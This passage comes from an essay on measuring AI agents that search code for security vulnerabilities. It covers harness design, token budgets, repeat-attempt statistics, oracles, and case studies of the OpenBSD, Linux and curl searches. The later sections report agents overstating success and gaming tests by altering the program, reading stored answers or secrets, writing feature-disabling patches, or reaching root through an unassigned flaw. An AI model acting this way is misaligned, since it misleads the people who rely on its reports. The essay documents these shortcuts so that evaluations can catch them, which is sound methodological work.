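| Limits per attempt | 50 million tokens and 24 hours, with no limit on steps or money |
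| Attempts | Ten per codebase, all included in the results |
| Feedback | The agent sees every sanitizer report and may submit as many files as it likes |
| Memory | Nothing carries over from one attempt to the next |
| Safeguards | Off, or the account's level of access, with refusals counted separately |
| Human help | None after the opening prompt |

Limits on steps and limits on money can favour different models. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested models on Cybench, a set of 39 hacking-contest challenges, with at most $2.10 per attempt. GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% and DeepSeek v4 Flash 86.4%, at a similar total cost, but GPT-5.5 averaged about 21 tool calls per attempt and DeepSeek about 145. CyberGym's original limit of 100 actions would have cut off many of DeepSeek's attempts and few of GPT-5.5's, so the gap between their scores would probably have been much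 wider.

The same experiment shows why safeguards should be recorded. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.4%, far below the older GPT-5.5, because it refused 106 of 117 attempts. It solved the other 11. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 and scored zero. These results are partly due to the harness, which ended an attempt at the first refusal, while a different harness might have asked again. Sol's score doesn't measure its skill, but the 11 successes don't prove that it would have solved the rest, since it may have refused the harder challenges more often.

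### Two harnesses, stage by stage

In Anthropic's harness, a model ranks the files, a separate agent starts on each one, and a final agent checks the bug reports. Carlini and colleagues run the program being tested in a container cut off from the internet, where each agent may add debugging code and use a debugger.

The security firm Mandiant, which belongs to Google, divides the work among many more agents. Help Net Security's *Google's AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities* describes its pipeline in five stages:

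1. One agent maps the codebase, works out what kind of software it is and marks the parts to skip, such as tests. A person reviews the result.
2. Other agents search every remaining file for places where outside input enters the program.
3. For each such place, an agent collects the related code, such as permission checks, from wherever it sits in the codebase.
4. Separate agents propose flaws. Some look for missing permission checks, and others for dangerous paths that data can take.
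5. Several agents judge each proposal, at a high "temperature", a setting that makes a model's output more varied. Another agent combines their opinions and sorts the proposal into confirmed, disproven or rejected.

Mandiant's consultants then try to reproduce every confirmed flaw by hand and throw out those that fail.

The designs differ mostly because they target different flaws. Anthropic concentrated on memory errors, which a sanitizer can confirm. Mandiant looks for flaws such as missing permission checks, which don't cause crashes, so it needs agents to argue about them and people to test them. Because its results include its consultants' work, an evaluator measuring the agents alone would need to know what share of the "confirmed" flaws the consultants could reproduce. Mandiant claims to have found more than 100 verified, high-severity flaws in two days of one investigation, but that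 share can't be calculated from this count alone.

In both designs, an early mistake limits what later steps can find. If Anthropic's ranking puts the flawed file near the bottom, the money may run out before an agent starts on it. If Mandiant's second stage misses an input, no later agent examines the code behind it. A single agent left to itself can return to a file it dismissed earlier.

A long search also needs a way to keep track of the work. Cloudflare, which runs its own harness, says security analysis takes hundreds of separate investigations that have to survive interruptions and avoid reporting the same bug twice. It says a prompt can't organise this. Cloudflare is describing its own product decisions, but anyone who runs a thousand attempts faces the same difficulty.

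### How much the harness adds

The cleanest evidence comes from experiments that keep the model fixed. Shi and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about twice as often in Claude Code as in OpenHands. In *SELFOP*, Ullah, Kaya and colleagues (2026) changed much less. They kept the model and the tools of OpenAI's Codex harness, and let the model rewrite only its own instructions and reference notes after studying its runs on fewer than 200 CyberGym tasks. One new instruction was not to submit a project's existing test files as PoCs, since those files exercise the repaired behaviour.

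They then tried each model with the instructions that the other had written. The table gives the success rates.

| Instructions | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 38% | 49% |
| Written by GPT-5.4-mini | 55% | 62% |
| Written by GPT-5.4 | 65% | 67.5% |

Better instructions added between 13 and 27 points. GPT-5.4's lead fell from 11 points with the original instructions to 2.5 with instructions it had written itself, a lead small enough to be chance. The larger model may have worked out some of what the smaller one had to be told. Testing both models with one plain prompt therefore partly measures how well each performs without better instructions.

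Since the agents had a description of each flaw, the experiment doesn't show how much improved instructions help an agent choose where to look. The gains also came from practice on the same benchmark.

Scores on practice tasks can also mislead the people tuning a harness. One simpler version of the method scored 50% on the tasks that Ullah and colleagues used to track its progress, but 39% on tasks it had not seen, barely more than GPT-5.4-mini scored with the original instructions. Anyone who adjusts a harness has to measure the final version on codebases they did not use while adjusting it.

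The figures from depthfirst are a vendor's claims, but the firm describes each change it made to the agent. The plain agent often built a reasonable file, saw no crash, and concluded that the test was broken. Telling the agent that the program would crash on a correct input raised its score from 30% to almost 38%. Letting it add debugging messages and rebuild the program raised the score only to about 41%, because the agent seldom did so. Adding a separate agent just to trace the data and add those messages raised the score to 48%, and adding helpers for small side tasks raised it to about 51%.

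The firm measured these steps on 50 tasks, so each task counts for two percentage points. A rise from 38% to 41% is too small to be meaningful with so few tasks, and even a rise of eight points is only four tasks. The final 53% comes from about 1,320 tasks and is much more reliable. The firm tested the submitted files on the original program, because an agent that can edit the code could insert a crash.

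gianfree-notes' *Synthesizing Multi-Agent Harnesses For Vulnerability Discovery* (2026), a summary of a paper by Liu and colleagues, reports that changing the harness alone can have an even larger effect, multiplying an agent's success rate several times on public benchmarks. This is plausible for a model that starts near zero, such as GPT-4 Turbo, which went from 0.02 to 0.71 when Glazunov and Brand gave it tools. It can't happen with current models on CyberGym, because they already score above 80% by themselves.

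AISLE is right that the harness matters a lot, but none of these experiments shows that models are interchangeable. For a fair comparison, I would run every model in the same simple harness, then again in the harness its developer recommends. If the models rank differently in the two setups, the rankings depend on the harness as well as the model.

### How results rise with the token budget

Models read and write text in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has done the most detailed work on how results on cyber tasks depend on the number of tokens an agent may use. Its tasks are hacking challenges and simulated networks, so its exact figures don't apply to searches of large codebases.

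In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported experiments with the security company Irregular, in which each agent could use up to 50 million tokens. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

AISI gives the example of a model that might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. On average, each doubling of the token budget adds about 5.4 percentage points. If the trend continued, the model would need about 2.4 billion tokens to reach 60%.

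In *More compute, more capability*, AISI later estimated the length of the tasks that the best models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. The estimate rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. Longer tasks take more tokens, so a low limit effectively excludes the hardest tasks first. Newer models also gained more from the extra tokens than older ones did, so a small budget can hide part of the difference between them. Among models released over the past year, progress appeared about 60% faster at the higher budget.

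McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, describe how to use one set of long runs to plot the score at every smaller token budget. They ran each model five times on each of AISI's 71 hacking challenges, with a limit of 50 million tokens, and recorded how many tokens each run had used when it first succeeded. A run that first succeeded after 12 million tokens counts as a success at any higher limit and a failure at any lower one. This works only if the agent doesn't know its limit, because an agent that expects to stop soon may work differently.

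To see whether the budget was large enough, they compared the score at the limit with the score at half the limit:

growth = (score at limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2.

If a model scores 57% at 25 million tokens and 60% at 50 million, its score is growing by about 10 percentage points for every tenfold increase in tokens (3 / 0.301, where 0.301 is the base-10 logarithm of 2). McFadyen and colleagues treat growth below 1 point as nearly flat. All ten models were above that on the hacking challenges, so 50 million tokens was too few to measure the most they could do.

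An agent's progress can level off for different reasons as its token budget grows. On The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, the curves for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview both flattened before 100 million tokens. Sonnet 4.5 had probably reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview had completed most of the steps and had little left to gain. In AISI's tests, an earlier version of Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens.

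In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on a better-defended network with no deliberately planted way in. With safeguards off, both models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra's median as 73.1 million tokens and 15.4 hours, so a limit of 50 million tokens would have turned at least half of its runs into failures. The result has weaknesses, including a configuration mistake that let the models reach protected machines more easily than AISI intended, but the effect of the limit doesn't depend on them.

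A low token limit can still be the right choice. AISI keeps a limit of 2.5 million tokens and a simple harness for one of its measurements because recent models solve nearly everything without the limit, which makes them hard to compare. It accepts that the figures understate what the models can do.

### The chance of at least one success

An evaluator can also spend a budget on more attempts. Suppose each attempt has the same chance p of finding a certain vulnerability, and the attempts are independent, so that the result of one doesn't affect another. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. Two both fail with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

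1 − (1 − p)^k.

If p is 0.001, an agent succeeds once in a thousand attempts on average. The chance that 1,000 attempts all fail is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of at least one find. For a 95% chance, the number of attempts k must be large enough that 0.999^k is at most 0.05, so the evaluator needs ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, or about 3,000 attempts.

When success is rare, a small difference in the success rate greatly changes the number of runs needed. o3 succeeded in 8% of runs on Heelan's smaller selection of code and 1% on the larger one, so a 95% chance of at least one success requires about 36 runs on the smaller selection and about 300 on the larger.

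The formula also gives an upper limit on the success rate of an agent that finds nothing. If an agent had a 26% chance of success per attempt, ten attempts would still all fail about 5% of the time. Ten failures therefore rule out only success rates above roughly 26%, and a test of ten attempts will usually miss a vulnerability that the agent finds once in 20 attempts. Even after 1,000 failures, the success rate could still be 0.3%.

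Published scores sometimes don't show how many attempts the model had at each task. According to *CT0* (2026), OpenAI reports Cybench scores for its GPT-5 models as "pass@12" over 16 runs, which is the chance that at least one of 12 runs drawn from the 16 succeeded. If only one of the 16 succeeded, the chance that it is among the 12 is 12/16, so the task counts as 75% solved although the model solved it in 6% of its runs. This measure is useful to a developer who wants to know whether a model could ever do something dangerous, but it isn't comparable with another model's score on a single attempt.

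### When attempts repeat the same mistake

CWE-bench can be used to check the formula because each model had four attempts at every task. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 67.1% of the time on a single attempt. If p were 0.671 for every task, it should have passed 98.8% of tasks at least once in four attempts, but it passed 79.2%. The tasks differ in difficulty, and the model failed all four attempts on about a fifth of them. More attempts help little when the model lacks necessary knowledge or misreads the same line every time.

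The harness can also cause the same failure in many attempts. Suppose one file in a 1,000-file codebase contains a vulnerability, and an agent that starts on that file has a 10% chance of finding the vulnerability. The harness ranks the files once and sends agents only to the top 100, which have an 80% chance of including the vulnerable file.

With 3,000 attempts, each of the 100 files gets 30. If the right file is among them, the chance of a find is 1 − 0.9^30, or 96%. There is an 80% chance that it is among them, so the chance for the whole search is about 77%. An evaluator who put the average chance per attempt, 0.08%, into the formula would expect 91%. More attempts cannot raise the true figure above 80%, because they all depend on the same ranking.

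Each of Anthropic's agents starts on a different file, so a thousand runs are not a thousand attempts at the same vulnerability. If only one agent starts on the flawed file, the other 999 add little to the chance of finding that flaw. Repeating the ranking, varying the instructions, or using more than one model can also make attempts less alike.

Running one attempt for longer is also different from starting again. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with several short ones that used the same total number of tokens. Separate runs helped most on question-and-answer tests and least on tasks where the agent works in an environment that keeps its changes. They didn't include the cyber tasks in that comparison. An agent in a large codebase builds up knowledge of the code, which favours a long run. But it may also settle on the wrong part of the program, which favours starting again,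 so an evaluator would have to try both.

### What the OpenBSD and FFmpeg searches cost

Carlini and colleagues spent just under $20,000 on about 1,000 runs of Mythos Preview, one of which found the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw. That run cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. A single run chosen at random would have cost about $20 and most likely missed the flaw.

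The search also produced several dozen other findings, so the right cost figure depends on the question. Finding this flaw, the most serious of the search, cost $20,000. If there were 40 findings in all, they cost an average of $500 each, though many were surely less serious. The $50 figure is only the cost of repeating a search whose answer is already known.

Even $20,000 is only a rough guide to the cost of finding another such flaw. One success in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 1 in 180 and 1 in 40,000. At $20 a run, the average cost of finding the flaw could be anywhere from about $3,600 to $800,000. Carlini and colleagues could narrow this range only by repeating the whole search several times on the same outdated version of OpenBSD.

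For FFmpeg, they report several hundred runs costing roughly $10,000 in total. The runs found several important vulnerabilities besides the 16-year-old one, and FFmpeg's developers had fixed three of them by version 8.1. If "several hundred" means between 300 and 700, each run cost between $14 and $33, about the same as for OpenBSD. FFmpeg's total was half of OpenBSD's mainly because there were fewer runs. Without the number of distinct, confirmed flaws found in each search, we can't tell which program's flaws cost less to find. Neither total seems to include the wages of the people who checked the reports.

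When an agent succeeds every time, the cost of its cheapest run is much less misleading. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model solved Zero Energy in all 12 attempts and that its fastest run cost about $50. The median cost was $168, about three times as much. In the OpenBSD search, the total cost was 400 times that of the successful run.

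TrendAI claims that its 97% score on CyberGym cost about $6,000 in model fees, or roughly $4 per success. The company also says that using an AI agent on a task that its fuzzer solved would have cost about $6. About 1,020 of its successes used a model, and at $6 each they would have cost about $6,100. Unless most of them cost less than that, the $6,000 total leaves almost nothing for failed attempts over 60 rounds of development. The system was also given descriptions of the flaws, so its costs are a poor guide to the cost of searching without such descriptions.

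### Setting the limit and the number of repeats

Irregular proposes to measure the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. This measure can help choose a limit. Suppose an evaluator makes 100 attempts, and every failed attempt uses up its whole budget:

| Limit per attempt | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 2 | $500 | $250 |
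| $20 | 10 | $1,900 | $190 |
| $60 | 12 | $5,460 | $455 |

AISI and Irregular found this pattern on their difficult tasks. A very low limit ends most attempts before they can succeed, while a very high one wastes money on agents that went wrong long ago. AISI suggests looking for the lowest point, here $20, which suits a company that wants to find many flaws for its money. But agents found two more flaws with the $60 limit, so the higher limit is worth paying for when the aim is to learn what a model can find.

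Fuzzers' results also vary by chance, so the people who test them faced the same questions earlier. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 32 papers and found problems with the experiments in all of them. It recommends running each fuzzer many times, with 24 hours per run as a baseline, and comparing the results with a statistical test. Short runs can favour a fuzzer that finds easy bugs quickly over one that finds more in the end. The same can happen with agents. Claude Opus 4.5 came last in CyberGym-E2E at $1 per task but first without a cost limit.

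Thirty long runs per codebase, which are affordable with a fuzzer, are expensive with an agent. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, a run cost about $10 on average and at most $60. Making 30 attempts on each of 20 codebases would cost about $6,000 per model at that average, or $36,000 if every attempt cost $60. AISI has published a tool, optstop, that reduces the cost by stopping the repeats on a task once the estimate is precise enough.

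How to divide the attempts depends on the aim. To compare the average success rates of two models, an evaluator learns more from 100 flaws with three attempts each than from ten flaws with 30 attempts each, because attempts at the same flaw tend to succeed or fail together. To learn whether a model can find a hard flaw at all, the evaluator needs many attempts at that flaw. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within a model's reach only if the model solves it in at least two of five runs, to exclude lucky successes. A model with a 10% chance per run would meet that standard only 8% of the time. In a search for real vulnerabilities, a vulnerability found in only one of five attempts still counts, and the evaluator should report it together with the four failures.

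## Deciding which reported vulnerabilities count

Success rates and costs per success both depend on what the evaluator accepts as a success. With patched flaws, a program can decide in seconds by running the agent's file on the old and new versions. In a search of current software no repaired version exists yet, so someone has to sort the agent's reports, in roughly this order:

| Step | Who or what decides | How it goes wrong |
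|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the failure | A program that replays the agent's file | A flaw that depends on timing may not appear in one replay |
| Confirm that it crosses a security boundary | A written rule about what an attacker may do, applied by a program or a person | The rule is missing, or conflicts with the software's documentation |
| Merge reports with one cause | Patches tried on each other's PoCs, and a person for unclear cases | A bad patch merges separate flaws or splits a single one |
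| Rate severity | The finder proposes, others review | A general score ignores how people use the program |
| Get the maintainers' verdict | The project's security team | An overworked team doesn't answer, and silence looks like rejection |

### Reproducing the failure

The replay has to run on a copy of the program that the agent has never touched. This copy can include all or only part of the real system. Depending on what the claimed flaw requires, the workflow in APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) can run one function alone, several components together, or the complete operating system in a virtual machine (a simulated computer). Its author used a virtual machine to reproduce a crash of the whole OpenBSD system.

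Running one function by itself takes little work, but it may cause a crash that can't happen in the real program. For example, the crash in Risse and colleagues' num_splits function would be impossible if every caller checked for zero. Running the complete system avoids this mistake, but it takes longer to set up and may lack the hardware that some code needs.

Replaying a PoC can also lead an evaluator to reject a real flaw. Suppose a PoC for a race condition works only 20% of the time, because two parts of the program have to act in a certain order. An evaluator who replayed it once would reject the flaw four times out of five. With 14 replays, the chance that the PoC works at least once is 1 − 0.8^14, or about 96%. Evaluators should therefore fix the number of replays in advance and label a report "not reproduced" rather than "false" if its PoC never works in those replays.

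### Crashes that don't matter and flaws that don't crash

A sanitizer crash proves that the program has a defect, but the defect's importance depends on who can cause the crash and what they gain. For the image with the 200-byte comment, the sanitizer prints the same report whether the harm is minor or severe. If the program is a viewer on someone's own computer and the worst result is that it closes, the user can reopen it. If a website uses the same code to shrink pictures that strangers upload, one stranger can stop the service for everybody, and the harm is greater still if the overflow lets the stranger run commands on the server.

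The evaluator has to write down the security boundary before the search starts, stating who the attacker is, what the attacker can send, and what should remain out of reach. For example, "A person who can upload a picture must not be able to stop the server or read other people's pictures" is specific enough to check.

Logic flaws have the opposite problem, because they can be real vulnerabilities without triggering a sanitizer. One security advisory for curl, a data transfer tool and library that runs on billions of devices, describes an example. An application could log in to one server using Digest authentication, then reuse the same connection settings for a second server, and curl would wrongly send the second server the login header meant for the first. The curl project had been fuzzing its code for years, but this flaw caused no memory error for a sanitizer to detect.

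A test could still catch this flaw automatically by running both servers and checking whether the second one receives the header. But somebody has to think of the rule "credentials for one server must not reach another" first. MobileCybench's probes also rely on rules that people thought of beforehand.

### Five oracles

| Oracle | What a positive result proves | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Sanitizer crash | The program misused memory on this input | Misses most logic flaws and doesn't show who could benefit |
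| Old version against new | The input triggers something that the fix repairs | Needs a fix, and a partial or overly broad one gives wrong answers |
| Secret value retrieved | The agent obtained data that should have been out of reach | Misses flaws that only change data or stop a service, and the agent may have got the secret another way |
| Model as judge | A second reading of the code reaches the same conclusion | Can repeat the finder's mistake |
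| Human expert | Someone who knows the software considers the flaw real | Slow and expensive, and experts disagree |

For the third oracle, the evaluator puts a long random value in a file that only an administrator can read. An agent working from an ordinary account has to report the value. The agent is very unlikely to guess it, so a correct answer is good evidence that the agent got past the access restriction, but it doesn't show which flaw the agent used.

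One benchmark can combine several oracles. Of tasks 18 to 25 in SEC-bench's *OpenAI Codex (v0.115.0) + GPT-5.4 (xhigh)* results, two count as solved because of an AddressSanitizer crash and six because of a sandbox violation, which means the program escaped the area meant to contain it. A sandbox violation is stronger evidence of a security problem, so a total that includes both should also give the count for each.

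Of these judges, only a model can assess thousands of logic flaws cheaply. OpenAI's *Patch the planet* describes a system in which agents look for variants of old vulnerabilities and specialised judging agents then examine the candidates. A second judge helps less if it tends to make the same mistakes as the finder. If each wrongly reports 20% of sound code as vulnerable, both will report only 4% of it when their mistakes are unrelated, but the full 20% when their mistakes are identical. GPT-OSS-20b made the same mistake about FreeBSD's patched function in all three of Fort's runs, so using it to check itself would not have caught the error. A judge that has to run the program is much harder to fool than one that only reads the finder's argument.

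### Merging reports with one cause

One missing check can make a program crash at different lines depending on the input file, and different flaws can make it crash at the same line. Comparing crash locations is therefore only a first step in sorting the reports.

Patches give a better answer. Suppose an agent submits images A, B and C, with a patch for each. The evaluator tries every image against every patch:

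| | Image A | Image B | Image C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch for A | no crash | no crash | crash |
| Patch for B | no crash | no crash | crash |
| Patch for C | crash | crash | no crash |

A and B probably have one cause and C another, so the three reports count as two vulnerabilities.

The accuracy of this method depends on the patches. If the patch for A made the program reject every image with a comment, it might stop C as well, and the count would fall to one. If the patches for A and B each added a guard at the line of the crash, neither would stop the other image, and the count would rise to three. Shi and colleagues saw some patches this narrow in CyberGym-E2E.

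Even perfect patches don't always determine how many vulnerabilities to count. For example, the AI Cyber Challenge's shadowsocks task had five identical overflows, which could count as one vulnerability or five. The evaluator has to choose how to count such cases before seeing which model benefits.

### Rating severity

Many organisations rate severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores each flaw from 0 to 10. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, objects to how people use these scores. Some security scanners look up a program's version number and raise an alarm if any CVE listed for it scores above a threshold. They don't check whether the flaw matters on the computer being scanned, and users have deleted parts of their operating system to silence the alarm.

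A model's own severity rating can be more specific because the model has read the code. Human reviewers checked 198 of Mythos Preview's vulnerability reports for Anthropic and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases, with a margin of error of about four percentage points.

The 89% agreement is more impressive if the reviewers' ratings varied widely. If they had rated 85% of the reports "high", a model that rated everything "high" would have agreed with them 85% of the time. A table comparing the model's ratings with the reviewers' would show whether the model can distinguish serious flaws from trivial ones. Agreement on severity is also different from precision, the share of reports that are real, and neither measures how many flaws the model missed.

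Few disclosed vulnerabilities are serious. Google's threat intelligence group counted 5,045 disclosed vulnerabilities in January 2026 and 10,740 in August, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says its AI pipeline found, patched 948 Linux security flaws* (2026). High-risk ones rose from 131 (2.6% of the total) to just over 350 (about 3.3%). If the only reported result of a search is the number of vulnerabilities found, almost all of them could therefore be minor.

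### OpenAI's Linux search, stage by stage

OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November 2026, describes an unusually large search of a single program, the Linux kernel, which has more than 40 million lines of code. The search ended with 948 local privilege escalation vulnerabilities, which let someone with an ordinary account on a computer gain full control of it (root access). OpenAI called the model it used only an "upcoming cyber model", but Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6 Cyber* identifies it as GPT-6 Cyber.

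Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* describes most stages of the process. One group of agents picked out the security-relevant parts of the kernel that ordinary users can reach, about 7% of the code. A second group read those parts and reported 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours. Other agents tried to trigger each one in isolated virtual machines and reproduced 1,724 in 30 hours. Agents then tried to build exploits on machines with the usual protections on. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI trova 948 vulnerabilità in Linux con un nuovo modello AI* adds the two figures needed to account for every report.

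| Stage | Reports left | What happened to the others |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by reading | 2,308 | |
| Reproduced in a virtual machine | 1,724 | 584 did not reproduce |
| Judged able to give an ordinary user root access | 1,238 | 313 could leak information, and 173 apparently did neither |
| Root exploit worked | 1,169 | For 69, the agents produced no working exploit |
| Distinct vulnerabilities | 948 | 221 were duplicates |

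(The figure of 173 assumes that no flaw appears in both of the other groups.)

Few of the reports that dropped out between the first number and the last were clearly false, so the 59% drop is not the model's error rate. The information leaks are vulnerabilities too. OpenAI's agents produced PoCs for 291 of them, and if those contained duplicates at the same rate as the root exploits, they would add about 236 distinct flaws to the 948. The duplicates were also real, although each flaw should count only once. The figure of 1,724 "vulnerabilities" probably includes many duplicates, because they were merged later.

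The 584 reports that didn't reproduce are the hardest to interpret. Punto Informatico calls them false positives, which would put the model's precision at 75%. But TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* reports that 3% of the remaining findings came from incorrect analysis by the model. If that means 3% of the 584, only about 18 reports were mistaken, and precision was around 99%. The others may describe flaws that need conditions the virtual machines didn't provide. The true figure could lie anywhere between the two, because a failed reproduction doesn't prove that a flaw is absent.

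An ordinary user should never have root access, so an agent that gains it has crossed a security boundary. Requiring root access is also stricter than requiring a proof of concept, as most benchmarks do, so the total of 948 includes only the flaws the agents found and could build a working attack on.

In the last step, according to Hardwareluxx, OpenAI grouped the exploits by their distinct candidate patches, which the agents had also written. If agents sometimes wrote two different patches for one flaw, the true count is below 948. OpenAI's security researchers should catch some of these duplicates, since they review every exploit, patch and proposed severity before anything goes to the maintainers.

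The run cost $1,213,430 in model fees. That is $526 per candidate, $704 per reproduced report and $1,280 per distinct vulnerability, so the cost "per finding" can more than double depending on what counts as a finding. These figures exclude the researchers' wages.

### The right result from the wrong flaw

In an early run, each of OpenAI's agents had a particular flaw to work on, and together they claimed 200 successful root exploits. When people checked, they found that 20 of the 200 had reached root through a different zero-day.

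These agents gained root access through a real vulnerability, but not the one they were assigned. Their success therefore doesn't show whether the assigned flaw is harmful, and the flaw they used may already be on the list under another agent's name. An evaluator who accepted all 200 would have 20 unsupported entries and perhaps 20 duplicates.

The secret-value oracle can't detect when an agent exploits a flaw other than the assigned one, because the agent obtains the same secret either way. MobileCybench detects this by running the exploit on a version that repairs only the assigned flaw. OpenAI tightened its rules and added an independent check that each exploit uses the intended flaw. With 20 errors in 200, the underlying error rate could have been about 6% to 15%, but these figures describe the process before the check was added, so they can't simply be subtracted from the 948.

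### How many were new, and who confirmed them?

By the time OpenAI finished its ten-day scan and manual analysis, 61 of the privilege-escalation flaws had patches in the main version of Linux. Another 43 had patches waiting, and 299 were being reported and discussed publicly. Help Net Security presents this as maintainers working quickly, while TechRadar takes it to mean that some of the flaws weren't entirely new.

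Both could be right, because OpenAI was sending reports during this period and also thanked other researchers for contributing findings. Even if other people had found all 403 independently, OpenAI would still be the only known finder of the other 545. To count zero-days properly, an evaluator has to record the date of each find and compare it with when anyone else reported the flaw.

At that point, maintainers had not published a verdict on most of the 948. OpenAI said it had sent hundreds of reports, starting with the most serious. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) requires a security engineer to review every machine-found flaw for accuracy and reproducibility before release. This review is a meaningful check, but the engineer works for the company whose model found the flaw.

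OpenAI also tried its system on an adapted copy of Google's kernelCTF, a programme that pays for exploits against a hardened version of Linux. The system produced 21 root exploits at a cost of $32,936, and OpenAI estimates that they would earn about $1.5 million if Google accepted them. Acceptance by Google would also provide an independent judgment of the results, which the main search mostly lacked.

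### Perfect on Firefox, one out of five on curl

All 112 Firefox bugs that Claude Opus 4.6 found and Anthropic reported were real, which is Anthropic's best precision figure. With a sample of this size, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%.

The result from curl looks very different. In May 2026 someone with access to Mythos Preview scanned curl's 178,000 lines of code for the project and sent Stenberg a report listing five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". After several hours of work, Stenberg and the rest of curl's security team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability, judged three to be false positives and classed the other as an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model had been "primarily marketing".

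These two results can both be accurate, partly because the Firefox figure counts real bugs, while Stenberg's counts vulnerabilities that the maintainers accept. The curl report also described about twenty bugs that it didn't class as vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found barely any false positives among them. Perhaps 22 of the report's roughly 25 findings were real bugs, which would be 88% by the Firefox measure. The maintainers accepted one of its five claimed vulnerabilities, a sample so small that the underlying rate could be anywhere from 1% to 72%.

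The reports also differed in their evidence. Anthropic could check its Firefox bugs by making the browser crash under a sanitizer. In the curl scan, agents read the files and the main session checked each candidate by rereading the source, so "confirmed" bugs had been checked only by a model.

Such a check can miss errors like the three false positives, which concerned shortcomings that curl's documentation already describes. Applications that use curl are therefore expected to allow for them. The model could have read the code correctly and still been wrong about the security boundary. Running the program wouldn't necessarily have revealed the mistake, since the behaviour was real.

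curl was also a harder place to find anything new. In the previous eight to ten months, other AI tools, mainly from AISLE, Zeropath and OpenAI, had led to between 200 and 300 repairs, including probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. Stenberg acknowledges that the earlier tools had more and easier bugs to find. His conclusion that Mythos Preview is at most slightly better than those tools is therefore weakly supported. He didn't ask how many tokens the scan used, and nobody ran the older tools on the same version with the same budget. He does say that the model may do much better on other code.

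### What maintainers reported afterwards

By late May, Stenberg had become more urgent about AI-assisted reports in general. In *curl up 2026 summary*, Stenberg (2026) writes that curl was receiving more than one security report a day, double the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate, and that their quality was far higher than ever before. The team had already confirmed twelve vulnerabilities for the next release, a project record, with about half the release cycle left.

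The flaw from the Mythos scan was due for the same release, so it is probably one of the twelve. The scan missed the others, unless most of them entered the code after the scan or had already been reported. So finding one flaw in 178,000 lines didn't mean curl had almost nothing left to find.

The last curl vulnerability rated high severity dates from October 2023, and all those found since have been low or medium. Stenberg still spent almost all his working days on vulnerability reports, because the team has to verify each one, find out when the flaw entered the code, write a patch and publish an advisory.

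Accurate reports can still be unwelcome. In another post, Stenberg discusses 45 findings that a scanning effort called OSS-Scanner sent to curl. Of these, 41 identified actual problems, a precision of 91%, but many were problems that no user had ever run into. He describes the severity of the findings as trivial and says curl may reconsider taking part if this continues.

Linux CVE counts have also grown. TechSpot reports that the kernel averaged around 500 CVEs per release between versions 6.9 and 6.19, about 1,000 from version 7.0 onward, and more than 1,500 in version 7.2, and that AI tools caught most of the recent ones. This is good evidence that the tools find flaws maintainers consider worth recording, but it doesn't show much about how severe those flaws are. For Firefox, however, Hardwareluxx reports that Mozilla rated the previously unknown vulnerabilities GPT-6 Cyber found as severe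 and fixed more than 60 findings.

An evaluator can finish counting only as fast as maintainers can review the reports. If each of OpenAI's 948 reports took only one hour to review, one maintainer would need about 24 full working weeks to get through them. If an evaluation waits two weeks for verdicts, its count will depend mostly on how busy the maintainers are.

### Agents that overstate success and tests that reward shortcuts

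An agent's own summary can't serve as an oracle, as the false claims of success in CyberGym and CyberGym-E2E showed. Such a summary may convince a reader because models write confident, detailed explanations whether or not the flaw exists.

Requiring proof creates another difficulty, since the agent may pass the test without doing the work the test was meant to measure. An agent told to make a program crash may take the easiest route to a crash, without intending to deceive anyone.

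| Shortcut | Protection |
|---|---|
| Changing the program so that it crashes | Replay the file on an untouched copy |
| Finding the stored PoC or the later fix on the machine | Remove both, including from the project's version history, and disconnect the internet |
| Crashing the testing software and not the project | Check which code the crash report names |
| Reading the secret from the place where the test keeps its answers | Create a new secret for every attempt and check it on another machine |
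| Writing a patch that disables the feature or rejects only the known PoC | Keep some of the tests hidden, and try new inputs that trigger the same flaw |

A bad patch is more likely to pass a project's tests when they cover little of the repaired code. Suppose a project has 500 tests, but none opens an image with a comment. An agent could fix a crash in the comment-handling code by deleting support for comments and still pass all 500. The evaluator can check for this gap before the search by removing the feature and seeing whether any test fails.

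People also need to read a random sample of the successful runs in full. If they read 50 and find no shortcuts, the rate of shortcuts could still be as high as 6%, but shortcuts in a fifth of the successes would almost certainly show up. They should also read some of the runs that the oracle rejected, since those may contain real flaws that nobody wrote a check for.

### The numbers to publish

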